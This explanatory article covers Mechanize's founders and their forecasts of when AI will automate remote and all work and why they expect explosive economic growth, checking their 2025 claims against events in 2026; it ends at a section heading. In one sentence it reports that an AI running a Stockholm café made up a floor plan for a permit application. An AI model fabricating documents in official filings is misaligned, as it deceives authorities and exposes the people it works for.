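# Mechanize's 2025 forecasts of full labor automation and explosive growth

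## Who founded Mechanize, and when did they expect AI to do all work?

Mechanize is a San Francisco company that makes training material for artificial intelligence and aims, in the long run, to automate every job in the economy. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil founded it in April 2025. All three came from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, such as the growth in computing power used to train new models. Forecasting was a large part of their work there, and they had already put many dates and odds on record before starting the company.

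The founders thought that full automation, the point at which AI and robots can do every job that people do for pay, was probably decades away, though Barnett expected it considerably sooner than the other two. They also thought it would probably bring explosive growth, meaning that the world economy would grow by 30% or more a year, compared with about 3% today. This combination was unusual, because people who expect such a large change usually expect it soon.

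Besiroglu co-founded Epoch AI in 2022, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *New AI Startup Wants to Take Your Job 'as Fast as Possible'*. Erdil and Barnett were researchers there. Erdil's interests included mathematics, statistics, economics and forecasting, and Barnett has a computer science degree from UC Berkeley. The two disagreed about timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. A timeline is usually a median date, meaning the forecaster thinks AI is equally likely to reach that level before or after it. Erdil and Barnett debated their timelines in *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*, a podcast episode that Epoch AI released on 28 March 2025. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which loosely means AI that matches people's abilities in all areas. Barnett opened by saying that Erdil had the most conservative timelines at Epoch AI and that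 his own were close to the most aggressive.

### The company and what it sells

Three weeks later, on 17 April 2025, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) announced Mechanize. The company would build simulated workplaces, tests and training data to "enable the full automation of the economy". They called the potential market "absurdly large", citing total wages of around $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. Those totals are a ceiling on what employers could save by replacing people, but they are a poor guide to what Mechanize might earn. They also include a great deal of manual work, which the company left for later. Besiroglu told TechCrunch that "our immediate focus is indeed on white-collar work".

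The first backers were the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, Patrick Collison (co-founder of the payments company Stripe), the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, and Marcus Abramovitch. A year later, the company raised another $9.1 million at a $500 million valuation, according to Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates*, so the new investors bought less than 2% of it. The same page lists 30 to 50 employees.

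Mechanize sells reinforcement learning (RL) environments to the leading AI labs. Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and reward, and these environments are simulated workplaces where the model attempts tasks and receives automatic grades. The labs do the training themselves, and Mechanize plans no consumer product. The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents to fully automate* describes environments with email inboxes, Slack, code editors and web browsers. Besiroglu told the New York Times that the work was "like creating a very boring video game".

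The June 2025 essay *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) describes one kind of training task, in which a model has to reproduce an existing program, such as one of about 10,000 lines that encrypts and decrypts files. The model receives a detailed written specification and has to write its own version from scratch. Automatic tests then check whether the new program behaves exactly as the original does. If it does, the model receives a reward, and training makes the steps that led to it more likely next time. Over many attempts, the model should learn to read instructions closely, notice its own mistakes and keep going through a job that might take human developers a month.

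Grading is easy here because the original program supplies the right answer. Much office work has no such reference, and an environment cannot teach skills it cannot grade. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *How to fully automate software engineering*, pointed to a customer who cannot say precisely what he wants, and to code that passes every test today but is hard to maintain in two years.

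The founders also thought that the labs had far too few environments. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning, trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. Barnett and colleagues estimated that these would take a person six years of continuous work, at five minutes each. They thought labs would need around 10,000 years' worth of tasks before they could usefully devote as much computing power to reinforcement learning as they were then using for the earlier stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. This shortage was Mechanize's business opportunity. But the founders doubted that rebuilding existing software, at any scale, would lead to full automation by itself, and they expected at least one further change of method after it. They could therefore consistently sell this work as the next step while expecting full automation to take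 a long time.

### The dates they gave

Most of the confusion about the founders' forecasts comes from conflating three milestones of increasing difficulty. The first is an AI that can do most of the work people do at computers. The second is the drop-in remote worker, an AI that can replace a person in any job done entirely at a computer. The third is full automation, which also includes all physical work, such as plumbing and nursing.

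Erdil and colleagues expected AI to write the vast majority of code soon, but thought software engineering might be among the last white-collar jobs to disappear entirely, because engineers would move on to planning, testing and coordinating. Press coverage was less careful to distinguish between automating most work and automating all of it. According to a caption in the New York Times report, which The Star in Malaysia ran as *This AI company wants to take your job* (2025), the founders believe they can eventually automate "most white-collar jobs", which is much less than the company's stated aim of automating all work.

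The table gives the long-range dates. Where a founder named a number of years, the calendar date in brackets is that number added to the year he spoke.

| Speaker | Date | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett | 2023 | AI radically transforms the human condition | 2047 |
| Erdil | November 2023 | Any job that a person could do remotely | 40 years (about 2063) |
| Erdil | 28 March 2025 | Any job that a person could do remotely | About 30 years (about 2055) |
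| Erdil | 28 March 2025 | Economic growth above 5% a year for a couple of years | About 35 years (about 2060) |
| Barnett | 28 March 2025 | Economic growth above 5% a year for a couple of years | 10 to 15 years (2035 to 2040) |
| Barnett | 28 March 2025 | Economic growth above 30% a year | 20 years or slightly more (2045 or later) |
| Erdil | 17 April 2025 | Literally all remote work | Around 2045 |
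| Besiroglu | 17 April 2025 | Literally all remote work | About 2040 or 2041 |
| Barnett | Mid-2025 | Any computer-based job | 10 to 20 years (2035 to 2045) |
| Besiroglu and Erdil | Mid-2025 | Any computer-based job | 20 to 30 years (2045 to 2055) |

The April entries come from an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, released on the day of the launch, in which Dwarkesh Patel asked Erdil and Besiroglu when they expected a drop-in remote worker. Erdil said "maybe for me, that would be around 2045", specifying that he meant literally everything a person can do remotely. Besiroglu asked whether Patel meant most remote work or all of it, then said that for all of it he expected a date five years or 20% sooner than Erdil's. Subtracting five years gives 2040, and cutting the 20-year wait by 20% gives 2041. He gave no separate date for most remote work.

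The Dwarkesh Podcast titled the episode *AGI is still 30 years away*, although 2045 was then only 20 years away. Patel seems to have had 30 years in mind, because right after hearing "2045" he asked why automating remote work should take "another 30" years, and neither guest corrected him. Erdil had given Barnett the same 30-year figure on the Epoch AI podcast less than three weeks earlier, for practically the same milestone. He may have shortened his estimate by a decade in between, but it seems likelier that his median was imprecise enough for him to give answers ten years apart. In that case, "2045" should carry less weight than people have given it.

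Barnett was not on that episode. On the Epoch AI podcast, he mostly forecast when economic growth would accelerate. He and Erdil had been discussing growth of 30% a year, and Barnett's median estimate for AI capable of producing it was 10 to 15 years, possibly less. His median for the growth itself was 20 years or a little more, because he was only 70% to 80% sure that even a cheap AI as good as humans at everything would push growth that high. His forecast for AI capability is the closest any of the three came to dating full automation. Erdil and Besiroglu gave dates for automating remote work instead. If that takes until the 2040s, automating all work will take at least as long.

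The mid-2025 figures come from The Decoder. Secondary accounts often combine them into a single range of 10 to 30 years for "the founders", but Barnett expected 10 to 20 years, while Besiroglu and Erdil expected 20 to 30. The Decoder's figures put Besiroglu at 2045 at the earliest, some years later than his own answer in April. The April answer is the better guide to his view because it is in his own words and he was explicitly distinguishing his view from Erdil's.

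Despite these medians, the founders did not rule out an early arrival. On the Epoch AI podcast, Erdil gave about a 15% chance that AI would match the human brain by the end of the decade, or 20% or 25% assuming that progress depends mainly on computing power. He and Barnett agreed that the chances were highest in the next ten years or so, while computing power was still growing fast, and then declined in a long tail, which makes the median later.

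### The bet of 2022

Barnett and Besiroglu had staked money on slow progress before. In April 2022 a post on the forum LessWrong put the chance above 30% that AI was three to seven years from extremely dangerous levels of capability. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, thought this a strong overstatement and offered to bet against it. They listed seven milestones and wagered that no more than one of them would happen by a set date:

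- AI scores above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.
- A lab trains a single model with more than 10^30 arithmetic operations, or on hardware that would cost $1 billion to rent.
- AI scores above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator.
- AI solves more than 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming test, on the first attempt.
- AI wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.
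- A robot washes dishes and puts them away reliably, at close to human speed.
- Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

Two people accepted the bet. Tomás B. put up $500 against the founders' $500, with a deadline of 1 January 2026. Nathan Helm-Burger put up $1,500 against their $500, with a deadline of 1 January 2030. At Helm-Burger's odds, the bet was worthwhile for Barnett and Besiroglu if their chance of winning was better than one in four, and Barnett wrote at the time that he expected to lose it. Several readers objected that anyone who needed such odds already had fairly short timelines.

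Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023 and Besiroglu on 23 December 2023, two years before the first deadline. In a post-mortem, Barnett criticized himself for not looking closely at the tests. Random guessing earns 25% on MMLU, about 80% of the MATH problems needed little more than plugging numbers into a formula, and faulty programs could pass the checks in APPS. He also wrote that the computing milestone would be met "easily" if the existing trend continued. Of the seven milestones, he still stood by the dishwashing robot.

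His timelines also shortened, by different amounts for different milestones. His median for an AI that scores very highly on college exams went from around 2030 to 2025 over two years. His median for one that radically transforms the human condition went from about 2070 to 2047. He thought the most likely year for that was around 2034, but regulation, war and other possible delays pushed the median later. He had insisted from the start that there was "a huge gap" between good scores on a handful of tests and an AI that remakes the economy. Losing a bet about test scores could not refute that, and the founders' 2025 case for long timelines relies on the same gap.

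### How they compared with other forecasters

In November 2023, Erdil debated timelines with Ajeya Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo, two researchers known for their AI forecasts. Erdil's timeline was 40 years. He described Cotra's as about a third of his, and Kokotajlo's as about a third of hers, or about four years. By March 2025 Erdil had shortened his timeline to 30 years, chiefly because AI companies' revenue had grown faster than he expected. Barnett's timeline was close to Cotra's, and he thought Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, was about as far ahead of him as he was ahead of Erdil.

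FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts how fifteen such forecasts moved between 2023 and April 2026. Besiroglu and Erdil come last in its list of names, which appears to run from the soonest date to the latest. Most of the forecasters moved their dates closer from 2023 to 2025, but the article notes Besiroglu as an exception. He moved his further away, which is surprising given that he had just paid out on a bet against fast progress. The comparison is rough because FutureSearch asks when AI will do most purely cognitive labor better, faster and more cheaply than people, and it acknowledges that this definition fits some of the forecasters only loosely. Erdil's 2045 date was for literally all remote work. That difference explains some of the gap between him and the rest, but hardly enough to account for one as wide as he described between himself and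 Kokotajlo.

Several forecasters, including Kokotajlo and Amodei, moved their dates later during 2025. Between January and April 2026, every forecaster in the FutureSearch data who changed their date moved it earlier. None of the three Mechanize founders seems to have published a revised date in 2026, although one mentioned in an interview or a short post would be easy to miss. Their 2025 forecasts therefore appear to be the latest they can be held to.

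## Why did they expect full automation to take decades, and how has that reasoning held up?

Erdil and Besiroglu explained the 2045 date most fully on Patel's podcast in April 2025. Erdil said that nobody can date full automation by extrapolating a trend. AI had automated only a tiny share of the economy, and extrapolating that share would suggest that the rest would take centuries, which he did not believe. He and Besiroglu preferred to count the major abilities AI had gained so far, guess how many it still lacked, and estimate how long those would take.

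### Counting the missing abilities

By Besiroglu's count, AI had gained about three major abilities in ten years, or roughly one every three years. It learned to play complex games such as Go and Dota, then to use language well, and then to reason abstractly, write code and do mathematics. Over the same period, the computing power used to train the largest models grew by nine or ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten), or about a thousandfold for each ability.

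Besiroglu suggested that AI might still need three abilities before it could do all remote work: staying coherent over very long tasks, acting autonomously as an agent, and understanding images, sound and video as fully as a person does. If AI gained one ability every three years, it would have all three in nine years, in 2034. If each ability required three more orders of magnitude of computing power, all three would require nine. Besiroglu thought only three or four were left, enough for one more ability, before data centers, power plants and chip factories took a sizeable share of world output. The late date therefore depends on the premise that computing power will run short. Without that premise, gaining one ability every three years gives a date about ten years earlier than Erdil's.

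Taken strictly, the computing rate gives a date well after 2045. The price of computing power has fallen by around 30% a year over the past decade, according to Wiblin (2026) in the 80,000 Hours Podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* If that continues, and spending on AI eventually grows only as fast as the world economy does today, each further order of magnitude of computing power would take about six years. The missing five or six would then take 30 to 36 years, which points to the 2060s. Erdil's 2045 lies between the two answers, so he and Besiroglu must have treated the count as a rough guide.

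The premise about computing power has held up fairly well. Renting an Nvidia H100 cost 50% more in mid-2026 than in December 2025, even though much better chips had come out since its release in 2022. Wiblin expects AI to use a huge share of the world's chip production by 2030. After that, AI companies can no longer grow by taking chips that would have gone into phones and games consoles, and he thinks progress may well slow down.

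The estimate of how much computing power each new ability requires looks shakier. Patel pointed out in the interview that once a model had learned from the text of the internet, teaching it to hold a conversation or to reason took only about 1% more computing power. He suggested that agency might take just as little. Besiroglu replied that reasoning seemed to need so little only because the labs had already built everything it depended on. In 2015 it would have required tens of thousands of chips and far more training text than anyone had assembled. He thought agency might also look simple in three or five years, because of other work done in the meantime.

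The change took about eight months, and Wiblin dates it to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In December 2025, tens of thousands of programmers found that they could leave the model to do substantial projects on its own. He knows of no better explanation than more computing power and more reinforcement learning. The world's supply of computing power was only tripling each year, so the labs cannot have used anything like a thousand times more of it. Besiroglu's rate was much too pessimistic if these agents count as the missing ability, which depends on how well they handle work outside programming.

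### Jobs and the skills they combine

Erdil thought people who expect fast automation greatly underestimate how complex jobs are. When Patel asked how much it would matter if AI could book a flight by the end of 2026, Erdil said he expected that a year sooner and that it would change little, because even travel agents spend only a small part of their time making bookings. Patel answered that the rest of computer work consists of similar small tasks. Erdil compared this to describing everything a person does as moving parts of the body. He said the difficulty lies in combining the movements, which are simple on their own.

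Two tests of office work fit Erdil's view closely. OpenAI's GDPval consists of well-specified computer tasks from 44 occupations. In September 2025, the best models beat experienced professionals on about 40% of them. By mid-2026, graders preferred the professional's answer to that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 less than 5% of the time, although by then the graders were AI models. AA-Briefcase instead tests models on a month of work in fields such as product management, with thousands of disorganized files and stakeholders who want different things. Fable met every requirement of a task only about 3% of the time.

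Wiblin also describes a café in Stockholm where the company Andon Labs put an AI in charge. The AI hired two baristas and found an electricity supplier, but it also made up a floor plan for a permit application and ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that could not cook them. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. The odd decisions are better evidence that AI still lacks something people bring to a job than the losses are, because most new cafés fail under human managers too. A forecast of 2045 depends on AI's performance on messy work catching up only slowly with its performance on tidy tasks. AI is clearly improving at messy work, but nobody has found a way to measure whether that gap is closing.

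### Moravec's paradox

The founders' other main argument was Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard are often easy for machines, and vice versa. Computers could multiply 100-digit numbers long before they could do almost anything else. Besiroglu gave an evolutionary explanation. Advanced language is perhaps 100,000 years old and chess is much younger, so evolution has had little time to make people good at either. It has had far longer to refine movement, perception and the pursuit of goals, so machines have much more to catch up on there.

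Impressive feats by AI models are therefore poor evidence of general ability. People who win programming contests are usually good engineers too, but the link is weaker among AI models. Besiroglu noted that OpenAI's o3-mini, then the strongest model at contest problems, was not the most helpful with real code.

Patel used the evolutionary argument to reach the opposite conclusion. He said that making and carrying out long-term plans separates people from other animals, so the ability must be recent too, and AI should learn it soon. Erdil disagreed that it was recent. He thought animals already pursue long-term goals, and that people differ mainly because language and culture give them far better material to learn from. The disagreement matters a great deal for timelines because it determines whether agency should be easy for AI, like chess, or hard, like walking. The coding agents that arrived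 in late 2025 support Patel's view, although the café is evidence for Erdil's.

### The counterargument from task lengths

Patel's main evidence for shorter timelines came from METR, a group that evaluates AI models. METR measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how many hours a human professional would need. That length had been doubling every seven months. If that trend continued, Patel said, by 2030 AI would be doing tasks that take a person a month or even a year. Erdil objected that METR's tasks were compact and had clear scores, whereas real research involves huge codebases and vague instructions.

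The trend has since outpaced Patel's figure. According to Wiblin, the length of tasks AI can complete has doubled every four months since mid-2024. By July 2026 the best models could often complete tasks of 12 to 24 hours, and METR had run out of harder ones to test them on. Reaching tasks that take a working month would require three or four more doublings, which at the recent pace would happen in the second half of 2027.

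Erdil's objection still applies, however. The tasks are still tidy software problems, and METR's human professionals start with no knowledge of the codebase, so an employee who knew it well might need a tenth of the time. Success rates also vary a lot between tasks at this limit, where models succeed half the time overall. As a rule of thumb, models always complete about a third of these tasks, sometimes complete another third, and never complete the rest, so an employer could not dismiss its staff on the basis of these results.

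### Software engineering and the next training method

In an essay of 30 May 2025, Erdil and colleagues applied the argument about combined skills to programmers and predicted that software engineering would be "one of the first, yet also one of the last" white-collar jobs to disappear. Compilers already generate nearly all machine code, and a web page feature that took large amounts of custom code in 2000 now takes a few lines, yet employment in the profession grew over those 25 years. They expected AI to take over the writing of code early, but thought companies would need people with engineering expertise until AI could do nearly everything a person does at a computer. By then, AI would have taken many other office jobs.

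In the essay, the founders attribute the long timeline to a shortage of training data for the skills AI lacks. Training GPT-4 on all the text that existed in 1980 would have failed however much computing power was available, and the founders thought AI agents similarly lacked the data they needed in 2025. Mechanize hopes to supply this data. Besiroglu had stressed a different bottleneck in April.

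In June, Barnett and colleagues predicted a "GPT-3 moment" for reinforcement learning. Before GPT-3, developers trained a language model and then tuned it separately for each task. GPT-3 could pick up new tasks from a few examples, simply because OpenAI had trained it on so much text. The founders expected the same from reinforcement learning once labs trained models in thousands of varied environments. They proposed getting the tasks from "replication training", in which models rebuild existing software. Training DeepSeek-R1 on tasks equivalent to six years of human work had taken about 6 × 10^23 arithmetic operations. Using a thousand times more computing power in the same way would require about 6,000 years' worth of tasks, so they gave a rough figure of 10,000 years. They compared this to the work that went into Windows Server 2008 or the game GTA V.

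Later in 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted that better environments would speed up progress much beyond the existing trend. He argued that labs had already been improving their environments, and that these improvements had helped produce the trend. He thought steady progress comes from many advances that each look like a turning point to the people working on them. He still expected environments to matter, and thought a lab could sensibly spend $1 billion on them.

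Greenblatt's account fits 2026 better. Progress across Wiblin's preferred index of 40 benchmarks sped up two- to threefold when reasoning models arrived in September 2024, then stayed at about that pace. Anthropic's version of the index jumped in 2026 with its Mythos model, probably because Mythos was a much larger model trained from scratch, but the pace soon returned to normal. A GPT-3 moment may still have happened gradually. Data on how far skills learned on automatically graded tasks carry over to other work would settle the question, but the labs do not publish it.

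### How the short-range claims turned out

The founders also made several claims specific enough to check against events.

| Claim in 2025 | Speaker | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to book a flight by the end of 2025 | Erdil | Not decidable, for want of a published test |
| AI will soon write the vast majority of code | All three | Borne out at Anthropic |
| Reasoning models do not connect ideas from different fields | Erdil | Overtaken |
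| No reasoning model has produced an interesting mathematical concept | Erdil | Not yet decidable |
| Finishing an unfamiliar new game would be a substantial update | Besiroglu | Not yet decidable; no clear case so far |
| OpenAI has about a 40% chance of reaching $100 billion in revenue | Besiroglu | Not yet decidable |

**Errands.** Nobody seems to have published a test of AI flight booking from the end of 2025. Erdil was probably right to within a few months, since the AI in Stockholm was handling harder paperwork by mid-2026. Larger errands remain difficult. The AI forecasting blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) reviewed its January predictions in August and found it unclear whether AI could organize a child's birthday party for 20 guests. It judged a wedding for 100 to be well beyond AI's abilities.

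Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude wrote 80% of the code the company merged into its software, and that each employee shipped eight times as much code as 18 months earlier. Anthropic is only one leading lab, but "soon" was a fair description. Wiblin adds that Anthropic's staff spend a shrinking share of their time coding, as the May essay predicted. It is too early to judge the essay's claim that the profession will outlast most other office work.

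**Mathematics.** In April 2025, Erdil said that reasoning models, despite their enormous knowledge, had never noticed a similarity between things in different fields or come up with a concept that a mathematician would find even slightly interesting. His claim about connecting fields was out of date by May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture about the unit distance problem. Wiblin explains that the model used a technique from a very different branch of mathematics.

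The second complaint is harder to judge, because solving a problem is different from inventing a concept. Solving a problem means proving or refuting a statement that somebody has already written down, while a new concept gives mathematicians a way of thinking that they can use on other problems. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) opens with the mathematician Bill Thurston's view that mathematics exists to produce understanding, not just theorems.

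AI can now solve problems of the highest difficulty. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent programs checked the proof.

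They also looked forward to mathematicians explaining its new ideas, so it may well contain concepts of the kind Erdil had in mind. It would still be hard to say whose they were, because Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). AI needs less help with other problems. OpenAI released 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt, as Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. AI's October proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, may be a better place to look for a concept. Human experts have already worked through it, and a mathematician called its implications "staggering" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

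These results are weaker evidence against the founders' timelines than the attention they received suggests. Because of Moravec's paradox, the founders had expected fast progress in mathematics and thought it would show little about automating ordinary jobs.

**Games.** In 2025 Claude could explain how to get out of Mount Moon, a cave in Pokémon Red, but got stuck there for 48 hours when it played the game. Erdil took this as a sign that models could not act on what they knew. Claude Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026 after months of play, and in June Fable finished a remake in about 50 hours. Besiroglu set a stricter test, which was to finish a game from the online store Steam that came out after the AI's training and had no tutorials or earlier version discussed online. The closest case in Planned Obsolescence is Slay the Spire 2, where AI agents won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty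 and none of 21 at a harder setting. The game is a sequel, and the agents had help from software built for it.

**Revenue.** Besiroglu gave no deadline for the $100 billion, and he said that reaching it would not change his mind much, but that around $500 billion would. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion in annualized revenue (a month's revenue multiplied by twelve) by July 2026. Anthropic alone had been at $47 billion in May, so OpenAI probably accounted for little more than half of the total. Even so, fast revenue growth was the main reason Erdil had shortened his timeline before, and growth has accelerated since.

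### Other late forecasts

Like the founders, some people in the AI industry expect a long wait. In July 2026 Wiblin described a split in the industry between people who thought superintelligence might arrive in 2028 and others who thought it was still 15, 20 or 25 years away (2041 to 2051). Erdil's 2045 forecast for a drop-in remote worker falls within that range. But superintelligence would far exceed human ability, so people who expect it around 2045 presumably expect a drop-in remote worker sooner than he did.

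Most forecasters have recently underestimated the speed of AI progress. Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with events and found that superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, and the general public had underestimated it the most. AI experts came closer but also expected too little. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a mathematics problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems, a set that includes the Riemann hypothesis. An OpenAI model seems to have solved one, on the Navier–Stokes equations, in September 2026, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed two months later. A week before Alpöge announced that proof, forecasters still expected one around 2035, according to a comment by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent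 Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

Most of these misses concern mathematics and programming, where computers can grade the answers and where the founders also expected AI to advance quickly, so they are weaker evidence about when AI will master every office job. But superforecasters also underestimated revenue, which reflects what customers pay for useful work rather than test scores. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed that by July.

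## Why did they expect explosive economic growth?

The founders expected the fastest economic growth in history once full automation arrived. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) made the case in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* while they were still at Epoch AI. They measure the 30% growth from the highest level that inflation-adjusted world output has reached in any earlier year, so a rebound from a disaster does not count.

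At 30% a year, the economy doubles in about 2.6 years. The Dwarkesh Podcast description of their April 2025 interview refers to an economy "literally doubling every year or two", which means growth of 41% to 100% a year. Over a decade, the economy would grow about 14-fold at 30% a year, 32-fold if it doubled every two years, and 1,024-fold if it doubled every year.

| Growth per year | Time to double | Size after ten years |
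|---|---|---|
| 3% (roughly today's rate) | 23 years | 1.3 times |
| 10% (China's catch-up growth) | 7 years | 2.6 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 14 times |
| 41% | 2 years | 32 times |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 times |

The 30% figure is the fairer one to judge them by, because they defined it precisely and argued for it in writing. With either figure, the forecast is conditional on AI being able to do practically all the work people do at a reasonable cost, and it doesn't include a date for that.

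### Labor that investment can produce

Economists usually explain output by labor, capital (machines, buildings, computers) and technology, which makes the other two more productive. A country can invest part of its output to get more capital but not more workers, and Erdil and Besiroglu think this is the main reason rich economies grow by only a few percent a year. AI that could do people's jobs would remove this limit, because a company could then add labor by buying chips.

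On Patel's podcast, Erdil put the elasticity of output at about 0.6 for labor and 0.3 for capital. An elasticity of 0.3 means that ten times the capital multiplies output by 10^0.3, or about two. Ten times the labor multiplies it by 10^0.6, or about four. Increasing both tenfold multiplies output by 10^0.9, or about eight, so output grows almost in proportion to labor and capital.

Better technology more than makes up the difference. The 2023 review describes an automated economy with two equations, the first of them for output:

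Y = A × K^β

Here Y is output, A is technology, and K is everything that investment can build, which now includes AI workers. The exponent β is the elasticity of output to K. The second equation is for technology:

growth rate of A ∝ I^λ ÷ A^φ

I is spending on research, and λ measures how much extra spending helps. φ measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as technology advances. In this model, growth accelerates when β + λ/φ is greater than 1. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated λ/φ at about 0.32 for the United States, so β has to be above 0.68 for growth to accelerate.

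With Erdil's elasticities, if investment can build only capital, β is 0.3 and the sum is 0.62, so growth does not keep accelerating. If investment can also build AI workers, β rises to 0.9 and the sum to 1.22. A 10% rise in output can then pay for enough extra workers, machines and research to raise output by more than another 10%, so the growth rate climbs as the economy gets bigger. Taken literally, the equations lead to infinite output on a finite date. Something outside the equations has to stop the process, and the main disagreement is about how soon that would happen.

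Erdil and Besiroglu also asked whether growth could be explosive with no new technology at all. That depends on the price of an AI worker. Starting from an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, they calculated that matching hardware cost about $15,000 in 2023. If the economy saves 20% of its output, their formula then gives growth of almost exactly 30%. The result is sensitive to the brain estimate. If matching the brain takes 10^16 operations per second, a high-end figure they accept as possible, each AI worker costs ten times as much and growth falls to about 6%.

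The founders' long timelines help their case because they allow time for computing power to get cheaper. Erdil and Besiroglu assumed that its price halves about every two and a half years, which would make an AI worker 16 times cheaper after a decade. However, their calculation leaves out the effect of demand on prices, and the rise in H100 rental prices during 2026 shows that this effect can be large. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robots. Erdil and Besiroglu put the price of an industrial welding robot at around $100,000.

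Besiroglu gave a simpler version of the argument on the podcast. He said an H100 cost about $30,000 and had roughly the computing power of a human brain. If it ran software as good as a person's, it could earn $50,000 to $100,000 a year, so it would pay for itself within a year and the economy could double about that fast. The numbers in the podcast description probably come from this calculation. It works only if owners reinvest nearly everything they earn and the price of AI labor holds steady while its supply doubles every year.

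In March 2025, Epoch AI released GATE, a larger model of the same process, with Erdil as first author. In GATE, spending on chips and research increases the computing power available to AI, which lets AI do a larger share of tasks. This automation raises output, which pays for more spending. The model also includes the cost of expanding quickly, and users can change its assumptions to see how growth responds. GATE is useful for working out what a set of assumptions implies, but it adds little independent evidence that AI workers would behave like the labor in the equations.

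### Objections to the growth forecast

Clancy and Besiroglu acknowledge in *The Great Inflection* that many economists doubt AI will speed up growth dramatically. The 2023 review considers nine objections and estimates the chance that each would block explosive growth.

Erdil considers regulation the strongest objection. The review gives it a 10% to 33% chance, and he said on the podcast that 10% to 20% would be reasonable for effective global coordination. His main reply is that countries compete, and AI would be too valuable, economically and militarily, for all of them to hold back. During the Industrial Revolution, England banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery. Smugglers got around the bans, and the government had repealed them by the 1840s. The comparison makes their case look somewhat stronger than it is, since a blueprint is far easier to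 smuggle than a data center. Erdil also conceded that the world has been surprisingly good at not pursuing some technologies, such as human cloning.

A second objection is that some tasks will resist automation and hold back everything else. Economists call this the Baumol effect. As most goods become cheap, spending shifts to whatever is still slow and expensive to produce. Besiroglu agreed that bottlenecks matter but complained that economists rarely say how much. The review tries to estimate their effect. Suppose AI does 90% of tasks at almost no cost, and people move to the remaining 10%. With a middling estimate of how easily one kind of work can replace another, output rises a hundredfold. If people still have to do 25% of tasks and it is much harder to replace one kind of work with another, output rises only eightfold.

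The annual growth rate then depends on how quickly the change happens. A hundredfold rise averages at least 30% a year only if it takes less than about 18 years, and an eightfold rise only if it happens within eight. These figures also depend on a practically unlimited supply of AI labor. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could run at most 100 million simulated workers.

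The founders' timelines make this objection harder to answer. If automation spread evenly over 30 years, a hundredfold rise would average only 17% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu answer that automating the last tasks is worth the most, because each one removes a bottleneck for all the others. Automating a constant 1% of tasks a year would give slow growth at first and extremely fast growth near the end. That is plausible, but it makes the forecast depend heavily on AI automating those last tasks.

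Physical limits look less serious in the short run. The sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and towns and cities cover only about 1.5% of habitable land. Erdil and Besiroglu think there is enough land and energy for output to grow roughly a hundredfold, even if neither is used more efficiently. At 30% a year, that growth would take about 18 years, so these limits might eventually end explosive growth but not keep it from starting. Factories and power plants also take time to build. The growth of China's capital stock shows that rapid expansion is possible, but 30% a year is about double the fastest single-year growth Erdil and Besiroglu cite for China.

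They put the chance that research getting harder would block explosive growth at only 1% to 10%. For that to happen, new ideas would have to become much harder to find than Bloom's estimate suggests, and cheap AI workers could still produce explosive growth without new ideas.

Erdil and Besiroglu thought explosive growth this century was "about as likely as not", which they define as 33% to 66%, if AI capable of most or all human work arrives. They considered anything below 20% unreasonably low. They gave five of their nine objections a 10% to 33% chance each of blocking explosive growth. If each had a 20% chance and they were independent, the chance that none of the five blocks it would be 33%. Erdil and Besiroglu expected the objections to be somewhat correlated, which raises that chance. By April 2025 Besiroglu sounded surer, saying he thought explosive growth would follow once AI could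 flexibly replace people.

### Why they rejected a software-only explosion

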